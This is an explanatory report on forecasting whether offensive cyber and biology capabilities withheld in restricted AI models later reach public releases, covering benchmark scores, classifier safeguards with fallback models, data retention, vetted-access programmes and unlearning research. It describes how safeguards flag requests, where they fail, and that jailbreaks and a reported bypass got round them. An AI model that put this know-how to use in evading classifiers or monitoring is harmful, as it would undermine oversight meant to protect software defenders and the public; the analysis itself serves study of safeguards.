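# Forecasting Whether Withheld AI Capabilities Return in Later General Releases

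## Withheld models and what counts as a capability returning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. The model could find security flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and write working attacks on them (exploits) better than all but the most skilled human specialists. Anthropic gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

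A withheld capability is an ability that a developer has shown in a model but does not offer to the general public. A restricted model is open only to users whom the developer has vetted. A general release is a model that anyone can use by signing up or paying. Forecasters try to estimate whether a withheld capability will reappear in a later general release, when that will happen, and what safeguards will come with it. The answers matter to people who defend software, because their head start shrinks once attackers can use the same ability.

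In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic strongly hinted that similar capabilities would be released later. It wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," but the same sentence gave an eventual goal of letting users deploy "Mythos-class" models at scale. Mythos-class is Anthropic's name for the tier above its Opus models. Anthropic said it first had to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

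The condition deserved more weight if the danger was real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was warranted here. He pointed to maintainers of Linux and of the download tool curl, who had begun to receive large numbers of good AI-assisted vulnerability reports. If he was right, a public version had to wait for working safeguards, but if the restriction was mostly marketing, Anthropic could release one whenever it chose.

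After a nine-week wait, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, published by Axios, contrasted the launch with the company's position in April, when it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Whether the withheld capability returned that day depends on how that capability is defined.

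### Model, ability, permission and name

Four things can return separately: the underlying model, the ability, the permission to use the ability, and the product name.

The underlying model is the trained system before anyone adds filters around it. Mythos Preview did not return in this sense, so the April sentence about it remained literally true. In June, Anthropic launched a successor, which it offered to the existing partners as an upgrade under the name Mythos 5. It told them to expect performance comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat better in most cases, at less than half the price.

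An ability can also appear in a model from another product line, where a forecaster who watched only the Mythos and Fable line would miss it. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, belongs to the tier below Mythos, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it equals or beats Mythos 5.1, then the newest restricted model, on every cybersecurity evaluation in the document. The margins can be small. On CVE Rediscovery, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current restricted model, lists 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

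Permission is what a user may do with an ability the model has. It varies from user to user, and a developer can change it without training anything.

The product name is the least informative of the four. In November 2026, seven months after the first announcement, "Mythos" still referred to a restricted product, and Anthropic's public products of the same class are named "Fable". Someone waiting for a public release called Claude Mythos would have missed that the public had been using Mythos-class models since June.

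### Withholding an ability and withholding permission

In April the public lacked the ability. Anthropic's own comparison, which Willison reproduced, started from vulnerabilities already found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6, the next-best Claude model at the time, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had put no blocking cyber safeguards on Opus 4.6, so users were free to ask it for exploits, but it could almost never produce them.

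In June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that can stop the main model from responding and pass a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The public product now had the capability, but buyers were not allowed to use it. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside the blocked areas, the two products were practically identical, and more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no handover to Opus.

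Press reports are sometimes unclear about how a released model differs from a withheld one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) calls Fable 5 a "scaled-down version" of Mythos 5, which suggests a smaller or weaker model. Anthropic says nothing about the model is smaller. A forecaster who took the phrase literally would wrongly conclude that the dangerous ability was still absent from public products.

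This difference affects forecasts because a developer must train, test and launch a new model to give the public an ability that current public models lack. Permitting a blocked ability takes a decision and a change of settings, so the developer can do it suddenly and reverse it just as suddenly. A blocked ability can also leak, unlike one the model lacks, because users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round the safeguards. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

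A later model may return only part of what was withheld. In Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, some of what the company withheld in April is missing, some is present but blocked, and some is available to any user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains far behind at turning them into exploits. Its classifiers let users search source code for flaws but block exploit generation, penetration testing (trial break-ins) and the scanning of compiled programs.

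### An ordered set of outcomes

"The capability returned" is too coarse a description for cases like these. The useful dividing line is absorption: the appearance of a withheld capability in the underlying model of a later general release, whether or not users can reach it. With permission added, there are four possible outcomes, from least to most open:

1. No return. No general release has an underlying model with the ability. Vetted users may still have it through a restricted model, as they did on 7 April.
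2. Absorbed but blocked for the public. The model beneath a general release has the ability, safeguards block it, and the developer lifts them for nobody outside.
3. Absorbed and open to vetted users. The public meets the same block, but users whom the developer has approved get a version without it.
4. Absorbed and open to all. Any customer can use the ability.

The launch of Fable 5 produced three different outcomes for three abilities, so a forecaster has to specify the ability before giving a probability. For writing exploits and carrying out cyberattacks, the outcome on 9 June was "absorbed and open to vetted users", because the partners received the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. For advanced biology, it was "absorbed but blocked for the public", because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and had announced but not yet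 opened a programme for vetted biologists. General programming ability, which had also been withheld from the public since April, was open to everyone from the first day.

People can reasonably disagree about whether "absorbed but blocked for the public" counts as a return. One view is that it doesn't, because a customer who asks Fable 5 for an exploit still doesn't get one, just as in March. The other is that it does, because access is now limited by a filter, which outsiders can repeatedly probe, rather than by a list of approved users. The first view is better for estimating what ordinary customers can do, and the second is better for estimating risk. Forecasters don't have to settle the dispute if they keep this outcome separate from the others.

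Opus 5 shows that part of a withheld capability can return fully in a general release. Searching source code for vulnerabilities was half of what made Mythos Preview alarming, and since July any customer has been able to do it with Opus 5, which Anthropic rates close to Mythos 5 at the task. But this freedom is narrow. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and as blocking most cyber work.

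### Who could use what, April to November 2026

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's announcements. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the date of the suspension, the *System Card* for the 5.1 models (Anthropic, 2026) gives their release date, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the release date of the newest pair. The Opus 5 launch date, 24 July, comes from press reports by Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, and by SiliconANGLE.

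| Date (2026) | General public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for eleven partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with cyber and biology requests blocked | Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted |
| 12 June | Fable 5 suspended; Opus and other models unaffected | Mythos 5 suspended |
| 26 June | Fable 5 still suspended | US government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
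| 1 July | Fable 5 back worldwide | Mythos 5 for those US organisations, with wider access under discussion |
| 24 July | Opus 5, which may search source code for flaws | Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5, with cyber safeguards | Mythos 5.1, as before |
| 6 October | No change | Three tiers of cyber access, covering Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 |
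| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, by application |

Anthropic has released five new models to public customers in five months, counting both product lines, and has not let them use any of these models to write exploits. Over the same record, the vetted group has grown steadily. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries before Mythos 5 appeared, and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. If this pattern holds, Anthropic seems much more likely to extend the withheld cyber ability by approving more users than by lifting the block for everyone, though seven months at one company is a short record.

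Access can also be withdrawn after release. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. The public could therefore use a Mythos-class model on 10 June and 2 July, but not on 15 June. Forecasters need to give each outcome a date and decide whether it must last or only be reached once.

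### Base rates, reference classes and updates

A forecaster considering a newly restricted model will usually start with a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to compare. The base rate is how often, or how soon, the event being forecast happened in that class, and it serves as a first estimate before the forecaster considers what is special about the new case. A probability update is a change to that estimate when evidence arrives. Its size depends on how much more common the evidence is in cases where the event happens than in cases where it does not.

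As an invented example, suppose developers have withheld ten comparable capabilities, and six of them reached the underlying model of a general release within a year. The base rate for absorption within a year is then 60%. Now the developer of an eleventh restricted model announces that it is testing safeguards for a public version. Suppose developers made similar announcements in five of the six cases where the capability returned and in one of the four where it did not. The capability therefore returned in five of the six cases with an announcement, so the estimate rises from 60% to about 83%.

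The same calculation in odds shows how much the evidence contributed. The starting odds of a return are 6 to 4, or 1.5. The announcement is 3.3 times as common among returns (five in six) as among non-returns (one in four), so the odds become 1.5 times 3.3, or about 5 to 1, which is again 83%.

Both the reference class and the definition of the outcome are open to argument. A forecaster who counted only cybersecurity cases might have four cases and three returns, for a base rate of 75% based on much less evidence. The choice of outcome matters even more. If the developer opened the ability to everyone in just one of the ten cases, the base rate is 10% for "absorbed and open to all", compared with 60% for absorption in the same ten cases.

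## How a withheld capability reaches a later general model

Since April 2026, withheld capabilities have reached the models underlying public products by three routes. Anthropic has sold the same model in restricted and public versions, new models have gained the capability as their general coding and reasoning improved, and the cheaper Opus tier has caught up with the restricted tier. The routes overlap, since a cheaper tier catches up mainly through general improvement, but they need separate forecasts because they differ in how soon the capability arrives and how much of it carries over.

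### One model sold as two products

The fastest route requires no new training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Anthropic states in the 5.1 system card that the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Anthropic launched the 5, 5.1 and 5.2 pairs this way, with both members of each pair released on the same day, so absorption was immediate and complete each time.

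The safeguards hide absorption from anyone who looks only at the public product's scores. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored like Opus 4.8 on tests that set off the classifiers. A small effect was still visible in November on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. A poor cyber score for a Fable model is therefore almost no evidence about absorption, so forecasters need scores measured with the safeguards off.

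Mythos Preview had no publicly released counterpart, so its abilities had to carry over to a newer model before they could reach a general release. Nearly all of them did, with one possible exception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed one of these tests, on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. According to the institute's findings, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card for Opus 5, no other model, including Mythos 5, had completed it by July. Three successes are weak evidence that an ability was lost, but a successor can be better overall and still worse at a particular task.

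### A by-product of general skill

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber ability to the model's strong coding and reasoning skills, and Anthropic's security researchers reported that they had not explicitly trained the model for it. If they are right, any developer that improves a general model's coding will tend to produce the same ability, even without intending to. In April, Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

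Some of the best evidence for this comes from another company's general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that in the UK institute's tests, it solved 71.4% of the expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network, though that network had no active defences. The institute concluded that cyber ability increasingly comes from general gains in autonomy and programming, without dedicated training.

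Anthropic says it did not optimise Sonnet 5, a model from the tier below Opus, for cyber tasks, and that any cyber skill it has probably comes from its general capabilities. The company says much the same of Opus 5. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards working attacks on 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Since neither model had targeted cyber training, the difference most likely comes from general capability.

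The same pattern appears in biology. Anthropic asked its models to predict which modified shells of a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Six weeks later, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on the same test.

This route is slower than selling one model twice, but its speed is easier to estimate. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If the trend held, an ordinary leading model would match Mythos Preview around November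 2026, and very probably by May 2027.

General skill is an imperfect predictor of whether a withheld capability has returned. At release, Anthropic's Opus 5 set records on some coding and office-work benchmarks and came close to Fable 5 overall, but it remained behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. A forecaster who looked only at the coding scores would have declared the cybersecurity capability fully absorbed two months too early.

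### The cheaper tier catches up

Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Mythos 5, at half the price. The scores below come from Anthropic, which ran the tests with safeguards off. The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. In the first row, for example, Opus 5 closed 40.9 points of a 41.5-point gap.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
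|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

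In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, a model looks for flaws from about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. It earns partial credit for a crash and full credit for taking control of the program. The Firefox test consists of 250 attempts on an old version of the browser whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed. It starts from crashes that an earlier model found, so it measures exploitation much more than discovery. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

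Opus 5 therefore had nearly all of Mythos 5's ability to find flaws, but only about a third to three-quarters of its ability to turn them into complete exploits. The UK institute found a smaller difference. In its simulated network attacks, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It completed the attack on one company network in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it was less consistent in the later stages.

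These results are compatible because the institute builds its networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can do well there without being especially good at writing new exploits. But the results could lead to opposite forecasts. Someone who defined the withheld capability as "attacking a small, weakly defended company network" would have counted Opus 5 as full absorption in July, while someone who defined it as "writing browser exploits" would not yet have done so.

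In biology, how Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 depended on the length of the task. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most short tests, including virology questions with images (0.59 against 0.56). Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a complete protein-design project, with a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run delivered 17 unranked designs after the model dropped part of the goal, and the other delivered none. In both runs, the model got stuck in long rounds of checking its own work. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the short tests alone would not have revealed this difference.

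On 1 September the restricted tier pulled further ahead. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. Opus 5.5 closed the gap three weeks later, and Anthropic has since published these three comparisons, which show it with its safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
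| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein binder design, 24 hours | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 leads Mythos 5.1 by only three to six points, and Anthropic gives no margins of error. This shows that the cheaper model had caught up, but not that it was clearly better. The CyScenarioBench scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table, where Anthropic used a nine-challenge subset, so they don't show that Opus models doubled their score between July and September.

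Long design projects were the weak point of Opus 5 in July, but by September Opus 5.5 was ahead of the newest restricted model on a 24-hour protein design benchmark. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology overall, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the restricted model below the company's higher danger threshold.

Opus 5.5 was the first model of a new family, which probably explains the sudden jump. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Opus 5, by contrast, belonged to the same generation as the restricted model it trailed. Opus 5 arrived five and a half months after Mythos Preview, which is somewhat earlier than the seven months Ho's trend implies but well within the interval.

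Claude Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper than Mythos Preview. It cost $4 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $20 per million of output, compared with $25 and $125 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*), an 84% lower price for at least comparable cyber ability. The next tier down may already be catching up too. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this model launched on 28 September with cyber limits that Anthropic had previously reserved for its best models. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark score, because a developer may tighten limits as a precaution, but Anthropic had considered lighter safeguards sufficient for Sonnet 5.

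### Trying to leave the ability out

A developer could try to improve a model's general skill without also improving the dangerous ability. It can suppress the ability during training, avoid teaching it, or remove the relevant material from the training data. Anthropic has tried at least the first two.

Anthropic tried to suppress Opus 4.7's offensive cyber ability during training. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026) links the model to Anthropic's plan to test new safeguards on a weaker model first. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the suppression, because Opus 4.7 was the weaker model overall. A proper test would compare Opus 4.7 with a second version trained the same way but without the suppression.

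The low cyber scores of Opus 4.8 also don't show that a developer can keep one ability out of an otherwise strong model, because a model that is far behind at both finding and exploiting flaws may be less capable overall. R&D World compared it with Mythos Preview and found that Opus 4.8 produced complete exploits on 8.8% of Firefox targets, while Mythos Preview did so on 70.8%. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.8 failed to score on 61.5% of targets and Mythos Preview on 23.3%. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.8 as much weaker at cyber tasks.

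Opus 5 is a better test because it was close to the restricted model in general skill. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it deliberately kept Opus 5 weak at exploitation by avoiding direct training on offensive cyber tasks. This can be only part of the explanation. Even without that training, Opus 5 produced 131 complete Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber skills, yet that model was better than Opus 5 at writing Firefox exploits.

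Another possible cause is the general weakness that gave Opus 5 trouble with long biology projects. Writing an exploit also takes a long chain of steps that all have to work, so a model that gets stuck checking itself could find a flaw but fail to finish the attack. If so, the gap would close as soon as Anthropic fixed that weakness, even without cyber training. Opus 5.5's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. If Anthropic also avoided cyber training for that model, the policy delayed full absorption by two months at most.

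Academic research on removing knowledge is more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to exclude texts related to biological threats. These models lacked the dangerous knowledge, showed no measurable loss of unrelated skills, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material. However, they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can often look it up.

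Removing knowledge after training seems to work less well. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly unlearned. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information. Customers usually cannot retrain a commercial model this freely, but its developer can, and may restore an ability by accident when training the next version.

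Filtering training data should be harder for cyber than for biology. Facts about a dangerous virus appear in particular documents, which a developer can leave out without making the model a worse programmer. Writing exploits draws on an understanding of memory, compilers and program behaviour, which the developer wants the model to learn because customers pay for it. Finding flaws is even closer to ordinary debugging, which may be why Opus 5 acquired that ability almost completely. No developer has yet shown that its models can lead in programming and stay poor at exploitation over several generations.

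### When to expect partial absorption

A later general model is most likely to gain only part of a withheld capability when it is a cheaper model from the same generation as the restricted one, as Opus 5 was. The parts closest to everyday paid work are then likely to arrive first. In cyber, the ability to find flaws would come before the ability to exploit them, and in biology, short analyses would come before day-long projects. The rest can follow quickly when the cheaper tier moves to a new generation. If a developer sells the restricted model itself with safeguards, the released model has the whole capability, although users may see only part of it.

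If a developer deliberately leaves a capability out of a model, the forecast probability that it returns should fall by less than the developer's description might suggest. The omission is a good reason to lower the probability for the next release, particularly if the developer has filtered out specialised knowledge and the model has no search tool. For cyber ability over a year or more, the record so far justifies only a small reduction. That record consists of two Opus models from one company, so a developer with a more thorough method could still be more successful at withholding the capability.

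The estimate also depends on whether general models are compared with a fixed target, Mythos Preview's performance in April, or a moving one, the newest restricted model. In July, Opus 5 was still below the fixed target on Firefox exploits, scoring 52.4% against 70.8%. The Opus line was behind the newest restricted model on 1 September, level or slightly ahead on 22 September, and behind again on 9 November, when Mythos 5.2 came out.

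## The safeguards attached to a general release

When a general release contains a withheld capability, the safeguards determine how much of it customers can use. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 three times in its first two months without releasing a new model. Forecasters therefore have to predict the safeguards as well as the model.

### One request through Fable 5

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5, such as one to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers).

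If a classifier flags the request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, a handover called fallback. The app notifies the programmer of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the programmer switches back. Software companies that connect to Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns only a notice that the model has stopped.

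With fallback, a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from a capable model. That lets Anthropic run stricter classifiers than customers would otherwise tolerate. But fallback only works if the second model is weak in the area the classifiers cover. Fable models now send biology requests to the newer Opus 5, while requests for offensive cyber techniques still go to Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is too good at cyber tasks to be a safe substitute. As the cheaper models improve, Anthropic may have to keep old models running for this purpose or go back to refusing requests.

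Anthropic says the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. They stopped all of Fable 5's offensive cyber work in tests where the company had switched fallback off, so that a flagged task ended. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the result shows how well the classifiers recognise plain requests but not how well they withstand an attack. On that point, Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards extremely strong.

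As another safeguard, Anthropic keeps all requests to Mythos-class models, and their answers, for 30 days, even when a business uses the model through another company's cloud. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests and for false alarms. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

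Data retention no longer applies to every customer. In September, Anthropic responded to customer complaints by announcing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and runs automated monitoring there. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses may use Fable with no retention. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November model, repeats this exception. Some of the largest customers may therefore be using a Mythos-class model without this safeguard.

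### False alarms and missed misuse

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback in the first days. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported similar complaints from security specialists, including Matt Suiche, who had set off the safeguards by asking for secure code.

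An example with one million sessions shows the trade-off. The first column uses the 5% launch figure as an upper limit. All other figures are invented, including the 100 sessions assumed to be serious attempts at misuse.

| Per million sessions | Strict classifier | Same classifier, loosened | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Misuse caught | 98 | 90 | 98 |
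| Misuse missed | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 49,902 | 19,910 | 19,902 |

Under the strict setting, only about one flagged session in 500 is dangerous. Loosening the classifier spares almost 30,000 harmless sessions but lets through eight more attempts at misuse, or one for every 3,750 sessions spared. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrongly flagged student who gets an answer from Opus loses very little, while one successful request for help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. Because the harms are so uneven, a developer can reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms for each dangerous session it catches.

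Every developer wants the safeguards in the last column, but building them takes research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The company chose to block nearly all biology at first and release the model for everything else. Crude safeguards can be enough for a launch, so a forecaster who assumes that a public version will wait for accurate ones may predict too late a date.

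Fallbacks are also unevenly distributed around the 5% average. Someone who uses Fable for accounting may never see one, whereas a virologist would see them constantly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. It argues that neither kind of score is satisfactory, because a test without the classifiers measures a product that the public cannot buy. But the score with the classifiers on is the right one for forecasting what customers can use.

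### How the safeguards changed after launch

The first change to the cyber safeguards made them stricter. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July after its suspension, it had a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic admitted would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Later changes reduced the number of interruptions. When Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, it expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, says most requests don't trigger a fallback. It adds that the company uses signals of an account's trustworthiness, which could mean that two members of the public get different treatment for the same request.

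On 7 August, Anthropic announced a second reduction of about 85%, this time for Fable 5 itself and only in biology. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define a harmful biology request, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on them. Fable 5 could then answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

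Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic still blocked exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs.

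Anthropic gives no comparable percentage for Fable 5.2 on the product page, and it still tells users on its help page to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work. Its billing rules suggest that the cyber classifiers remain less precise than the others. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, but only in biology, distillation and AI development, the categories where it says false alarms are rarest. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage.

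These percentages cannot be combined into a current overall rate. The 60% figure covers cyber interventions in one product and is measured against safeguards that Anthropic had already tightened in July. The 85% figure for August covers biology fallbacks. Unlike the 5% at launch, neither is a share of all sessions.

They are also weak evidence of whether Anthropic will open the most dangerous abilities to everyone. Between July and November, it removed false alarms and allowed one defensive activity, searching for flaws, but it blocked exploit writing as firmly in November as in June. A 60% drop in interventions therefore does not mean that Anthropic is 60% of the way to unrestricted access.

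### Access for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved users do work that their public safeguards block. The table lists the routes as the companies describe them in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and September announcement, and in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Route | Who can get it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
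| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Professional biology research and development |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Code review, malware analysis, testing of repairs |
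| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders, in a limited preview | Authorised penetration testing and trial attacks |

Before 6 October, Anthropic's cyber programme had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Even the highest tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction, among other things. Members must generally accept data retention, except for organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos.

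The lowest tier, Defense Access, is easy to enter. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply by proving their identity and describing their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, only about fifty organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Mythos is still restricted, since Anthropic approves each applicant, but it is now open to a much larger group. The checks are stricter for offensive work. A company seeking Red Team Access has to document its testing team or its record, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

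An approved company also may not pass the ability on to its own customers. By default, members may work only on their own systems. Anthropic will consider allowing some services for clients, but the clients may not prompt the model themselves. Without this rule, one approved company could turn a restricted model into a general release by reselling it.

The life sciences programme is newer and more selective. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants by 1 September. Members use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional biology, and the model's other safeguards stay on. Biology therefore moved from "absorbed but blocked for the public" to "absorbed and open to vetted users" about three months after cyber did.

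OpenAI's scheme begins with a model anyone can use, GPT-5.5, which it released in April with standard safeguards for the public and fewer refusals for verified defenders. In one of OpenAI's examples, the default version refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote one. Neither version would run the exploit against a live system, a task OpenAI reserved for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

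On 7 May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a hacking model that it is keeping from the public. OpenAI says it trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in ability over GPT-5.5. It warned that the new model might not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. The public model already had most of the ability, so OpenAI was withholding permission to use that ability.

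The capability in GPT-5.5-Cyber had already reached general release two weeks before the model was announced, so forecasters would be wrong to treat it as withheld and wait for its return. The same may not be true of later models with similar names, since OpenAI has said it expects to offer defenders more capable cyber models. Forecasters should compare the restricted and public versions on the same test before deciding what the developer has withheld.

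### The dispute over hidden limits

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing chips for them, and at first it did not intend to tell users when it did so. It announced in the model's system card that it would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, rather than hand the requests to Opus. According to Willison's quotation from the card, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

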